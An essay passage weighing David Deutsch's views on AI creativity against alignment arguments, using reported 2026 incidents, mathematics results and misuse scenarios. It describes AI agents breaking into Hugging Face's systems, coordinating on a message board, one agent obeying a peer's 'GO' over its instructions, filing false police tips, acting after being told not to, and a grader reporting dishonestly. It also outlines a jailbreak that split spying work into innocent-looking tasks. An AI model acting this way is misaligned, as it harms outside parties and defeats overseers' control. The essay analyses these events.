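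These cases matter because several of them didn't arise in hacking exercises. A break-in is less surprising when someone has asked the agent to practise hacking, but nobody would expect one to follow from a request for hospital statistics. Some cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October also didn't arise in hacking exercises. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and got data from a state website without paying for it.

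California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the complaint mentions at least 80 incidents and accuses the company of running dangerous tests without adequate protection. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026) adds the allegation that OpenAI itself admitted to that number in an internal investigation. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and complains that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. No court has yet tested either side's claims.

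It is hard to work out from all this how often agents misbehave. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harmful things that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) notes that companies typically took 70 days to disclose them, and fully explained the cause in fewer than a quarter. This count can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. AISI and Anthropic do give rates, of about 8 per cent and 0.004 per cent of runs, but their tests were so different that neither figure is much of a guide to how an agent would behave in an ordinary office. Cross also cites a Salt Security survey in which nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised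 action by an agent in the past year, but the figure doesn't separate confirmed cases from suspicions, which can rest on little evidence.

### Faulty tests or the predicted danger?

Many engineers would say the attack isn't very mysterious, because people built powerful tools for breaking into computers, told them to do it, switched off the safeguards and left a gap in security. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's later experiments support this view. When it ran the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and controls that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring chains of thought, but wasn't using it on the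 tests that led to the attack. It believes the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Deutsch could easily accept this account. He told Werkhoven that the first version of an AI won't be as good as the tenth, and that people need to supervise an AI properly at first, even where it seems unnecessary, and step in at once when it makes an error. OpenAI did badly by that standard. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. But this kind of failure is familiar, and companies know how to correct it.

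Alignment researchers can accept all these facts and still think the incidents are what they predicted. Instrumental convergence requires only a capable system that persists in its goal and gathers whatever helps achieve it. It doesn't require malice. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might be useful to the group. AISI says that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, and that such deception had been largely theoretical until recently. Open access explains how the agents reached real computers, but not why so many used it after writing that they shouldn't. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

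The two sides disagree mostly about what will happen next. If the problem lies in how companies set up their tests, incidents should become rarer and smaller as the tests improve. If it lies in training by score, capable systems should find other routes when one is closed. The disclosures of October and November don't settle this, because most of the incidents took place in May and June, before OpenAI strengthened its controls. The dishonest grader of 6 October came afterwards, which suggests that the controls haven't removed the tendency. But OpenAI disclosed that case within ten days, after taking months to disclose the earlier ones, which counts in favour of the engineers.

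Nothing in the record comes near a catastrophe. The investigations describe stolen credentials, some private data, damaged websites and a lot of work for other people; according to Centrum.cz, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. The agents were also easier to stop than the machines in Omohundro's or Bostrom's arguments. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of them noted that their credentials had stopped working, and then waited. The record doesn't show that an agent could hold on to power against people trying to take it away, or that any agent has wanted to. It also doesn't show that more capable systems would be as easy to stop.

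### Obedient to whom?

Not all the agents at OpenAI took part. Some read the message board, wrote that the activity there was clearly unethical, and went back to their own work. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover this. Then a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

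Deutsch would probably not accept the refusals as an early sign of his disobedient thinking machine, because an agent can apply a standard that training gave it without having created any of its own. If that is what happened here, the agents that refused were the most obedient in the sense that mattered to OpenAI, because they served its interests while their fellow agents urged them not to. The agent that went ahead was also obedient, but to its fellow agents rather than to OpenAI.

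Deutsch's comparison with a slave leaves out the difficulty of telling whose instructions to follow. A slave knows who the master is, but an agent receives text from its developer, its user, websites and other agents, and all of it can look like an instruction. An agent that is very willing to follow instructions but bad at judging who is entitled to give them will do what a stranger tells it. Werkhoven had asked Deutsch about AI that responds to cyberattacks on its own, where this weakness would be especially serious, but Deutsch answered only about cars and guide dogs.

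Developers are trying to train agents to be more suspicious, and this may have side effects. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to somebody who had no right to see it, but the agent never ran them. OpenAI isn't certain of the cause, but it suspects the training meant to teach its models to resist instructions hidden in the text they read.

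## Can a system without creativity defeat people who have it?

An agent that ignores its owner's wishes can do great harm only if people fail to stop it, and critical rationalists have a reason to expect that people will succeed. People can think of things that nobody has thought of before, which Deutsch thinks an AI can't do, so in a long enough struggle somebody should find a move that the machine can't counter. One LessWrong commenter who summarised Deutsch's views concluded that humanity wouldn't have a hard time stopping an uncreative AI from doing something dangerous, but Deutsch's own argument is narrower.

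### Creativity forced into one channel

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch writes that forcing a person's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes that person worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He calls this fortunate for civilisation, because it weakens civilisation's enemies. His evidence is prehistory, when cultures diverted nearly all human creativity into copying elders. He points out, against Bostrom, that these people didn't turn the planet into paper clips. They couldn't solve unexpected problems, and the resulting stasis delayed "the transformation of anything into anything".

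Applied to a paper clip machine, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The machine would meet a great many obstacles, including people who wanted to stop it.
2. Nobody can foresee all of these obstacles, so its designers can't supply the answers in advance.
3. Overcoming an unforeseen obstacle can take a new explanation, or a new goal or standard.
4. A mind that can care only about paper clips will be unable to create many of these.
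5. So it will get stuck, and people who can think freely will get the better of it.

Deutsch is writing here about persons whose creativity somebody has damaged, but a system with no creativity at all should be even worse off. Suppose such a machine controlled a town's factories and had prepared for a power cut. Its opponents could still bribe its suppliers, change the law, flood the market with free staples, or do something nobody had anticipated. To defeat the machine, they would need only one approach that it couldn't counter.

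The evidence from prehistory is less favourable than Deutsch suggests. He says prehistoric people's knowledge, though crude and full of dangerous errors, was good enough for them to outclass every other large organism and quickly become the top predator. People he describes as "reduced to AIs" therefore still dominated all their rivals. But those rivals had no creativity either, so this doesn't show that an uncreative system could defeat creative people.

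His account of why those cultures stood still is more awkward for him. A culture consists of memes, ideas that pass from one person to another. Deutsch argues that the evolution of memes, like that of genes, tends to favour faithful copying, which requires people to suppress attempts at progress. On this account, memes, which don't think, kept creative people from improving anything for thousands of centuries, even though every generation began as children full of new ideas. Deutsch can reply that the memes needed human help, since he holds that only human action can suppress people's innovation without killing them. A machine would probably need human help too, but one that can talk to people may be able to get it.

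### The trading machine

In an interview recorded in January 2022, Patel asked Deutsch about an AI with a narrow goal that would give its creator a lot of power. His example was a deep learning program that studies financial history and makes its owner a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch answered that anyone who wanted power might do better to invent a weapon or a better mousetrap. He said the inventor of the paper clip could have made a fortune too, and all the value would have come from the idea. He thinks the same is true of a "dumb arbitrage machine", which profits from price differences too complicated for other traders to look for. Its owner gets rich by having thought of a way to search for them.

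Patel objected that modern programs don't work like this. AlphaZero learned to play board games from an almost blank neural network, so he asked whether a similar program could fairly be said to have worked out the right trades for itself. Deutsch said this was "possible in chess, but not in the economy", because arbitrage can capture some value but most economic value comes from new knowledge. For example, somebody thought a smartphone would be worth having when most people expected it to fail. Deutsch says an AGI could have had that idea, but no AI could.

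This is a good answer to who deserves credit for the money, but Patel asked about power. Deutsch's comparison with a weapon counts against him here, since a weapon has no ideas and can still kill people. If a machine took a trillion dollars from other investors, they would have lost the money no matter who thought of the method. Deutsch's smartphone example suggests that an AI couldn't create much new value, but taking or destroying value may require much less creativity. He could reasonably reply that there may not be a trillion dollars of mispriced assets to take.

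Evidence about forecasting also suggests that people without deep explanations can do well in competition. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that pundits with big ideas forecast much worse than people who collect every scrap of data and put numbers on their beliefs. Deutsch replied that anyone with a really deep explanation would be making money from it instead of writing newspaper columns. He once bought Apple shares when everybody expected the company to go bankrupt, because he thought he knew something that others didn't. Deutsch's reply may well explain why pundits are easy to beat. But a trading machine would compete with ordinary investors as well as with the people who have the best explanations, and it might succeed by beating only the ordinary investors.

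### What the wolf's program can handle

Deutsch's example of a wolf is a strong reason to doubt that a system without creativity fails whenever it meets something new. The program in the wolf's genes lets it chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen. But the wolf can't handle a *kind* of difficulty that the program doesn't provide for.

Deutsch illustrates this with a dog stuck in a bush. The dog can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of briefly making matters worse to get out. He adds that such a move isn't particularly complicated, and that an animal's program could easily include it if its ancestors had often needed it. So whether an uncreative system can handle a difficulty depends on what went into its program. A language model's training text includes a large part of what people have written about getting out of difficulties, with many examples of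 making things worse first, so fewer kinds of difficulty should be new to it than to a dog. Some will still be new to it, and people trying to stop it can look for those.

Two weeks before the interview, Patel had published an essay called *Contra David Deutsch on AI*. It argues that the idea of universal explainers is wrong because "it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". A podcast about ideas like Deutsch's replied in two episodes. *Episode 53* treats the essay as a defence of IQ and asks whether Patel, or even Deutsch's fans, portray Deutsch's view accurately. It compares Patel with Brett Hall, a prominent defender of Deutsch, who argues that all people have the same capacity to learn and differ only in what interests them. In *Episode 54* the hosts criticise Patel's own theory, which they call "Hardware+Scaling", but credit him with admitting that it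 has problems.

Even if Hall is right about people, that doesn't make uncreative machines any weaker. He and Patel can agree that a wolf is very capable, and disagree only about whether its ability is a smaller amount of the same thing people have. Patel's later essay *What fully automated firms will look like* is more relevant to the danger, because it emphasises advantages that have nothing to do with raw IQ, such as how easily people can copy and merge AIs. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the related point that ranking minds on a single scale puts narrow AI below people because it does so few things, even when it does them better than any person.

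### Resistant bacteria

Evolution creates no explanations, but it produces pathogens that resist medicines people developed using explanations. Researchers for the Global Burden of Disease project estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that bacterial resistance to drugs directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played a part in 4.71 million.

Bacteria can defeat a drug without anticipating it or knowing how it works, because there are so many of them. Suppose one cell in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a certain drug, and a patient's infection contains a billion cells. About ten cells are then resistant before treatment starts. The drug kills the others, and those ten multiply.

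People have a good reply, and it depends on an explanation. A doctor who understands how resistance arises can prescribe two drugs that work in unrelated ways. If resistance to each drug takes a separate one-in-100-million mutation, a given cell has both with probability

(1/10⁸) × (1/10⁸) = 1/10¹⁶

so an infection of a billion cells has only about one chance in ten million of containing such a cell. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. If they gave the drugs one after another, the bacteria could acquire the mutations one at a time.

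Vaccination went further and wiped out smallpox. Evolution has no foresight, so pathogens can't devise a response to such methods. It is also usually slow by human standards, although resistance to a new drug can appear within a few years. A critical rationalist can therefore say that people defeat pathogens once they understand them well enough, and that pathogens win only where people lack the knowledge or fail to use it. This is plausible, but pathogens can still do harm while they are losing. People have understood the basic mechanism of resistance for decades, and resistant bacteria still kill more than a million people a year.

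The comparison with bacteria understates the risk from AI in some ways and overstates it in others. A fast-growing bacterium divides about every 20 minutes, and a program may be able to test millions of variations in that time. A language model's guesses are also far from blind, because human writing has shaped them. But bacteria live in our bodies and reproduce without our permission, whereas an AI runs on expensive computers that people own and can switch off.

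### What can happen before the dead end

Deutsch told Walker that progress within a fixed set of ideas will "always run into a dead end". Even if that's true, a system may do a lot of harm before it reaches one.

Suppose a system has to get past *k* obstacles that nobody foresaw, and gets past each with probability *q*. Its chance of getting past all of them is *q*^*k*. If *q* is 0.9, the system has a 59 per cent chance of getting past five obstacles but only about half a per cent of getting past 50. Turning a planet into paper clips would presumably involve thousands, so on this assumption Deutsch is right to find that story incredible, but a theft or an act of sabotage might involve only five.

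If the system gets three independent tries at each obstacle, it gets past a given one with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999, and past all 50 with probability 0.95. Deutsch would object that the tries are not independent, because a machine that can't think of uranium will fail to think of it on the third try too. Trying again can help a system that failed through bad luck, but not one that lacks a necessary idea. People can also use the time after a first failure to prevent a second try.

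### Mathematics in 2026

Open problems in mathematics should be full of unforeseen difficulties, since capable people have already tried the approaches they could foresee. Fortune (2026) dates AI's rapid progress on these problems from mid-2025, when models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry. By July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when certain polynomial functions can be reversed. The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentator's newsletter, quotes an assessment that brute force was "highly unlikely" to have located this counterexample, and infers that finding it took some creativity. But ruling out brute force doesn't establish creativity in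 Deutsch's sense. Evolution produced the bombardier beetle's boiling spray, which brute force wouldn't have located either, without explaining anything.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI claims that it can. Smithsonian Magazine describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out until the equations fail. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model worked on the problem for 88 hours, and formalising and verifying the proof took another 17. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* notes that the problem has no clear practical value, and that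 scientists don't expect real water to behave like this.

Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the results it judged significant into 372 groups. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

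The model made some mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors in less than 24 hours. An internal audit had found a wrong sign in one argument, and two other papers depended on that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 more papers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted says the collection solves hundreds of open questions, but the panel hasn't endorsed the findings. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a tiny share, but one day is far too short to find most of the mistakes.

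Many of the other proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians intended it. After that, Lean can check the proof with unusual reliability, which makes mathematics well suited to an uncreative search. If each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of giving a correct proof, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one, and Lean can identify it. Without a checker, a person would have to look through the attempts to find it.

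A correct proof may also explain very little. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы* relays an article by Melissa Lee, who describes a senior colleague's attempt to read one of the manuscripts. The problem had long especially interested him, but the manuscript was so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check another prominent result and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination. One model's reply doesn't refute another model's proof, but the colleague's experience fits Deutsch's account well. The oracle Deutsch imagines could also give physicists correct answers without helping them understand why those answers were correct.

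### Results outside OpenAI's collection

Results on other tests are more mixed. Within a fixed budget, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 problems in the Erdős set of FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The 722 manuscripts may give too favorable an impression, because OpenAI chose which of its own results to publish, whereas Epoch also counted the failures.

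ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to what Deutsch means by unforeseen difficulties. It puts the player into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A critical rationalist could fairly point out that people designed every game and decided what counted as winning. People also wrote the software that raised the score by 37 points, but that software helps the model keep track of a game and doesn't supply the rules.

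The critical rationalists' best recent evidence comes from research that has no known answer to check against. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The researchers got a similar result when they repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two cases is a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. But this is roughly what we should expect if people can carry out known methods by applying existing knowledge but need creativity to judge what is worth saying.

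### The dilemma

Either the successful results in mathematics required creativity in Deutsch's sense, or they didn't.

If present AI systems had some creativity, Deutsch would be wrong to call them the opposite of AGI. OpenAI would have produced at least some creativity by training a program to meet testable objectives, which he says can't lead to AGI, and progress in AI would sometimes be progress in AGI. Since he thinks creativity is all or nothing, he would also have to consider whether companies were already keeping persons as tools. If they were, his warning about a slave revolt would apply to present systems.

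If the results didn't require creativity, a program with no understanding can answer questions that the best mathematicians couldn't answer for decades. In that case, lack of creativity sets no clear limit on what a system can do. People who rely on that lack for their safety would need to know which tasks require creativity, and most people would have named research mathematics among the first.

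Some people expect training to produce creativity eventually. The Deep Dish, a newsletter, distinguishes intelligence, agency and creativity in Deutsch's sense, arguing that a calculator has intelligence without agency and that an amoeba has agency with hardly any intelligence. In a reply published there, a reader argued that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning, or training by reward, will select for creativity and agency because both help solve the problems people want AIs to solve, and that evolution gave them to people for much the same reason. Deutsch gives a different history of the mind, but selection produces creativity in his account too, so he can't rule out that training might do the same.

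Deutsch would more likely say that the results didn't need creativity. He could treat open problems in mathematics like chess: somebody else chooses the problem, the program searches for a solution, and Lean or a referee checks it. On this view, an uncreative system can't go beyond problems for which someone can state a test of success in advance. No test in 1990 would have picked out the smartphone, for example. This limit is real, and it makes the second half of the dilemma weaker than it first appears.

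But many harmful tasks have a clear test of success. A program breaking into a bank's computers can detect when it has got in, and one moving money can check the balance. A long campaign against a whole society would be different, because nobody could specify in advance what would count as progress at every stage, and the society would keep changing its response. Deutsch's limit therefore gives some protection against the largest catastrophes that alignment researchers describe, but much less against harm that takes a few steps, each with a clear test of success.

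### Did people supply the creativity?

Critical rationalists can escape the dilemma by saying that the results did require creativity, and that people supplied it. Deutsch gave this kind of answer about the trading machine. He also told Walker that a universal computer comes with almost no knowledge built in, so the difficulty is in creating the knowledge that goes into its program.

The Navier–Stokes result gives this explanation some support. Kakaes writes in his Quanta column, *Transformation*, that mathematicians directed OpenAI's 10,000 agents and that a long research programme had made the result possible. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had made significant progress on the problem in August, and that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before it set its model to work. OpenAI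 denies the accusation. If Buckmaster is right, the decisive idea may have come from people, and the model did the enormous work of completing it.

This explanation is harder to extend to the other results. It's unlikely that people gave the model a decisive new idea for each of 372 groups of problems, but OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how many hints they contained. The creativity might also have come from the training text. Mathematicians have published a vast number of methods, and a model trained on them may solve a problem in one field with a method from another. Deutsch could say that the people who invented the methods did the creative part, though he gives human inventors credit for creating something when they combine earlier ideas, as an architect does in designing a new skyscraper.

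Even if people supplied all the creativity behind an AI, that would do little to reduce the danger. A wolf is dangerous to a rabbit even though evolution created the knowledge in the wolf's genes. A dangerous AI could use much of what people had already worked out, including methods that the people trying to stop it had never learned. They would have the advantage only if they could come up with something new in time. Deutsch is probably right that they often could come up with something new, but it might take them years, as it often does for medical researchers after bacteria become resistant to a drug.

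### What observations would count

Critical rationalists could protect their view from any evidence by declaring, whenever an AI succeeds at a task, that the task hadn't needed creativity. By Deutsch's own standard this would be a bad explanation, because it could be adjusted to fit anything. Sweetly Rational's *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense* accuses Hall of something similar, a "retreat to unfalsifiable ground", though this is only the critic's side of their exchange. The critic proposes a measurable test of whether a system's organisation regenerates the conditions for its own existence. A clock fails this test, but a cell passes it without explaining anything. The critic therefore has to add requirements about complexity, and it isn't obvious that these would pick out creative systems.

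Deutsch himself is less open to this charge, because he told Altman in advance what would impress him. Some of his sympathisers are also cautious. Yarrow, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who calls *The Beginning of Infinity* a favourite book, regards its arguments as creative conjectures. Yarrow looked for academic philosophers who discussed the book seriously but found few.

Mathematicians could provide some of the missing evidence by studying the proofs that survive checking. If they can trace every important step to a published method or a hint in the prompt, Deutsch's view that the program only applied existing knowledge will be much more plausible. A proof would weaken his view if it contained a new concept that mathematicians adopted because it explains much more than the original problem. A model that found an important question nobody had given it, and had good reasons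 for pursuing it, would be even stronger evidence against his view.

None of this would show how well people could defend themselves against a system without creativity. Researchers could test that by letting an agent attack a closed network while human defenders changed anything they liked, including in ways nobody had tried before the agent's training ended. If the agent regularly got stuck after the first real surprise, this would support the critical rationalists' confidence. The agents that simply waited when Hugging Face revoked their credentials are a small piece of evidence of this kind. If the agent kept finding ways around new defences, people couldn't rely on a lack of creativity to stop it, even if Deutsch was right that it had none.

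## Does progress protect people against misuse of AI?

AI agents can do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. People can also use them to do harm deliberately, and can supply the creativity the agents may lack. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch says that all the existential dangers the growth of knowledge poses today come from weapons in the hands of "the enemies of civilization". The weapons he mentions are warped or enslaved AGIs, warped teenagers, and "any other weapon of mass destruction". He doesn't name AI that is not a person, but a capable enough system would fall under the last item. His remedy is for open societies to keep creating knowledge faster than their enemies do.

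### The advantage of open societies

In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch attributes all evils to insufficient knowledge. He calls this view optimism, and describes it as a way of explaining failure, not of prophesying success. If the laws of physics permit something, only not knowing how to do it can prevent it. People can therefore find a defence against a computer virus or an engineered disease, unless physics forbids one. Deutsch adds that physics may forbid a solution in the time and with the resources available, so the principle doesn't guarantee a defence before the attack.

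Whether the defence arrives in time depends on who learns faster, and Deutsch thinks destructive people tend to be bad at making progress. Knowledge grows through criticism, so a dictator who punishes people for questioning his aims will probably also hear less about the faults in his rockets. A fanatic who puts one idea beyond question similarly limits his own thinking. Deutsch told Harris that several societies had tried to institutionalise a tradition of criticism, but only the European Enlightenment succeeded. As Patel understands the conclusion, creative, optimistic societies will invent safety technologies faster than static, totalitarian societies can invent destructive technologies.

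This also gives Deutsch a reason not to slow down. In his dialogue with Pinker, he told Walker that there might be a case for a moratorium on some kinds of research, but that bad actors would ignore it if the research could give them a military advantage. A moratorium would then mostly hold back people who comply with it.

Nuclear deterrence gives the argument some support. Deutsch thinks other civilisation-ending weapons have not spread because Enlightenment countries have nuclear ones. A state that attacked America with germs would face a nuclear reply, even if America had no germ weapons. He says this gives us "decades of leeway" to suppress hostile states. But while deterrence works on governments that want to survive, it works much less well on attackers who don't, or whom nobody can identify.

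The premise about destructive people also describes only a tendency. Deutsch points out that Japan had made biological weapons by the 1940s and used them on China, and he thinks it could have built an atomic bomb if it had spent enough. North Korea has since built one. Neither was an open society, and North Korea did not have to discover nuclear fission, because physicists elsewhere had already published it.

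Deutsch doesn't think the advantage is secure either. He told Harris that only a small part of the world's population has inherited the tradition of criticism, and that failed cultures may respond to the West's success in ways that don't involve creativity, which he called "very, very dangerous". He said that most people in the West don't know what keeps their civilisation stable, and compared them to passengers on a submarine who think it is a motorboat and want to open the hatches for a better view.

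### Cowen's objection

Patel put the argument about open societies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected humanity to last only about another 700 years. Cowen replied "maybe", but said that destroying things has long cost much less than building them. He asked what would happen when a new bomb costs $60,000, or when somebody makes a mistake like those of the Cold War. On this view, defenders could know far more than attackers and still lose, because an attacker has to break only one of the many things they must protect.

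Others had made the same point. Schneier (2017) argues in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that more powerful technology lets a single attacker or a small group cause more destruction than ever before. Martin Rees had given a similar warning in a lecture reported in Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006). He expected a global village to have its village idiots, and with so much power available to individuals, "just one could be too many".

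When Patel relayed the objection, Deutsch answered that people have become safer throughout the history of civilisation. Plagues once killed a third or a half of the population, and might have killed everyone. For most of the past two million years, a ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped out our ancestors, whereas now, he said, it "will just mean higher taxation". He doubted that people had the technology to end civilisation even if they tried. He said that an accidental nuclear war would have caused vast suffering, but that some people would have survived and resolved never to let it happen again. He thought the West was mostly handling the "bad guys" wrongly, but not badly enough to threaten its existence.

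Most of this is about a different danger from Cowen's. Asteroids have become less of a threat because people learned about them, but a human attacker can learn about the defences and choose another target. Deutsch's answer also sets a very high bar, since an attack could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave plenty of survivors. And it is hard to reconcile with his remark to Harris that humans might need to misuse their knowledge only once to end everything. The two claims are consistent if the fatal knowledge doesn't exist yet, but Cowen was asking about the time when it does.

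In his dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch conceded most of Cowen's point. He said that a country now needs a much smaller share of its wealth to make nuclear weapons than in 1944, and that this trend will continue. Pinker wondered whether anyone would have paid for the first bomb if there had been no Nazis. If no one had, later countries would have had no recipe to follow cheaply. Deutsch replied that this would have delayed them only by a fixed amount, at a cost that would also fall over time. He added that we haven't solved the problem of spreading the Enlightenment to bad actors, and will have to eventually, "otherwise we're doomed". He and Cowen still disagree about whether people will solve that problem before the weapons become cheap.

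Cheap destruction isn't always easy, however. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at more than $20 billion in today's money, but the cost of the B83, a later American bomb, at only about $8,000 per kilotonne of explosive yield. In a sense, destruction has already reached Cowen's price. But nobody can buy a kilotonne at that price, because the bomb needs materials that are very hard to make and governments guard them. Defenders can do a great deal if an attack depends on a scarce ingredient. An attack that depends only on software has no ingredient like plutonium, and anyone who has a copy of the software can make another.

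### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019, Bostrom stated the most general version of the worry as a hypothesis. He supposes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point provide capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Nielsen quotes Bostrom's three-part definition of that condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. There is no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it.

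Bostrom's main thought experiment is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Nobody in the 1930s knew they would be hard to make, so people were lucky that they were. He also compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning harmless or useful, but if the urn contains a black ball and people never stop drawing, they will eventually draw it.

Deutsch told Patel that the urn is the wrong picture, because every white ball that people take out reduces the number of black ones left. A vaccine or a better way to test software can turn a future catastrophe into a nuisance. Suppose an urn holds 990 white balls and 10 black ones. Under Bostrom's rules, anyone who keeps drawing is certain to reach a black ball. But if each white ball drawn also turns a black ball white, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the first ten draws will all be white, which would leave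 no black balls in the urn.

But Deutsch would need to show that discoveries usually work this way. Some add black balls. Bostrom's own example is the DNA synthesis machine, which helps medical researchers but could also help someone make a germ weapon. The order of discoveries matters too, because a vaccine that arrives late can't protect people who have already caught the disease. Deutsch admits that the next ball could be black, and says only that all arguments that it *will* be are fallacious. That is a fair reply to a prophecy of doom, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

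Nielsen imagines a planet that gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Its air is carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, so its inhabitants have never seen one. Its sands are grains of magnesium with a thin inert coating. A little oxygen and a strong enough spark would set the sand alight, and the fire would spread across the planet, drawing more oxygen from the carbon dioxide as it burned. The inhabitants couldn't suspect this until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and by then anybody could start the fire. A critical rationalist can answer that ignorance wouldn't keep them safe either, since the fire might start by accident, and only people who understood the chemistry would think of clearing firebreaks.

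Nielsen thinks it is an open question whether our world is like this, but that it would be unreasonable on present evidence to be confident that it isn't. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and government stay as weak as they are now.

Bostrom and Deutsch both think that people who would destroy civilisation, given the means, are a standing danger, and that the present arrangement can't last for ever. Bostrom's hypothesis points towards stronger policing and global government. Deutsch wants to spread the Enlightenment until hardly any such people are left. He would object that a government strong enough to watch everyone could suppress the criticism on which all defences depend. This is a serious drawback, but his remedy has a weakness too, because by his own estimate even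 the best societies still produce a few dangerous people, and cheap weapons make each of them more dangerous.

### Borrowed skill

Deutsch's argument compares how fast two groups create knowledge, but an attacker who can use other people's knowledge doesn't have to create any. The hijackers of September 2001 couldn't have designed the airliners they used. A capable AI system that is not a person lets attackers use skills they have never learned, as well as machines they couldn't have designed. It can write a program, explain the chemistry or draft a convincing letter for them, and it doesn't need to understand what it is doing.

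A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Deutsch's estimate of how many children grow up dangerous implies about eighty such people in the world. Suppose a certain attack takes a skill that one person in a thousand has, and that the eighty are as skilled as everyone else. The chance that at least one of them can do it is

1 − 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. If a program gives the skill to anyone who asks, all eighty can do it. Deutsch would say that the eighty are probably worse than average at learning difficult things. That lowers the first figure, but it does nothing to the second, so it makes the program's contribution larger.

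The calculation leaves out a lot that favours defenders. Most attacks also take materials, money, patience and accomplices who won't report the plan. The program gives the same skill to billions of people who would rather prevent an attack, including many whose job is to do so. But the calculation does show where Deutsch's premise stops helping, because enemies' dullness or dogmatism protects people only as long as those enemies have to do their own thinking.

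If the enemies of open societies can copy each new AI system some months after it appears, their abilities grow as fast as the open societies' own, only later. Faster progress then no longer leaves them further and further behind in time. People are protected by the delay and by what they manage to do during it.

### What attackers have done so far

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. They had persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences, and had split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

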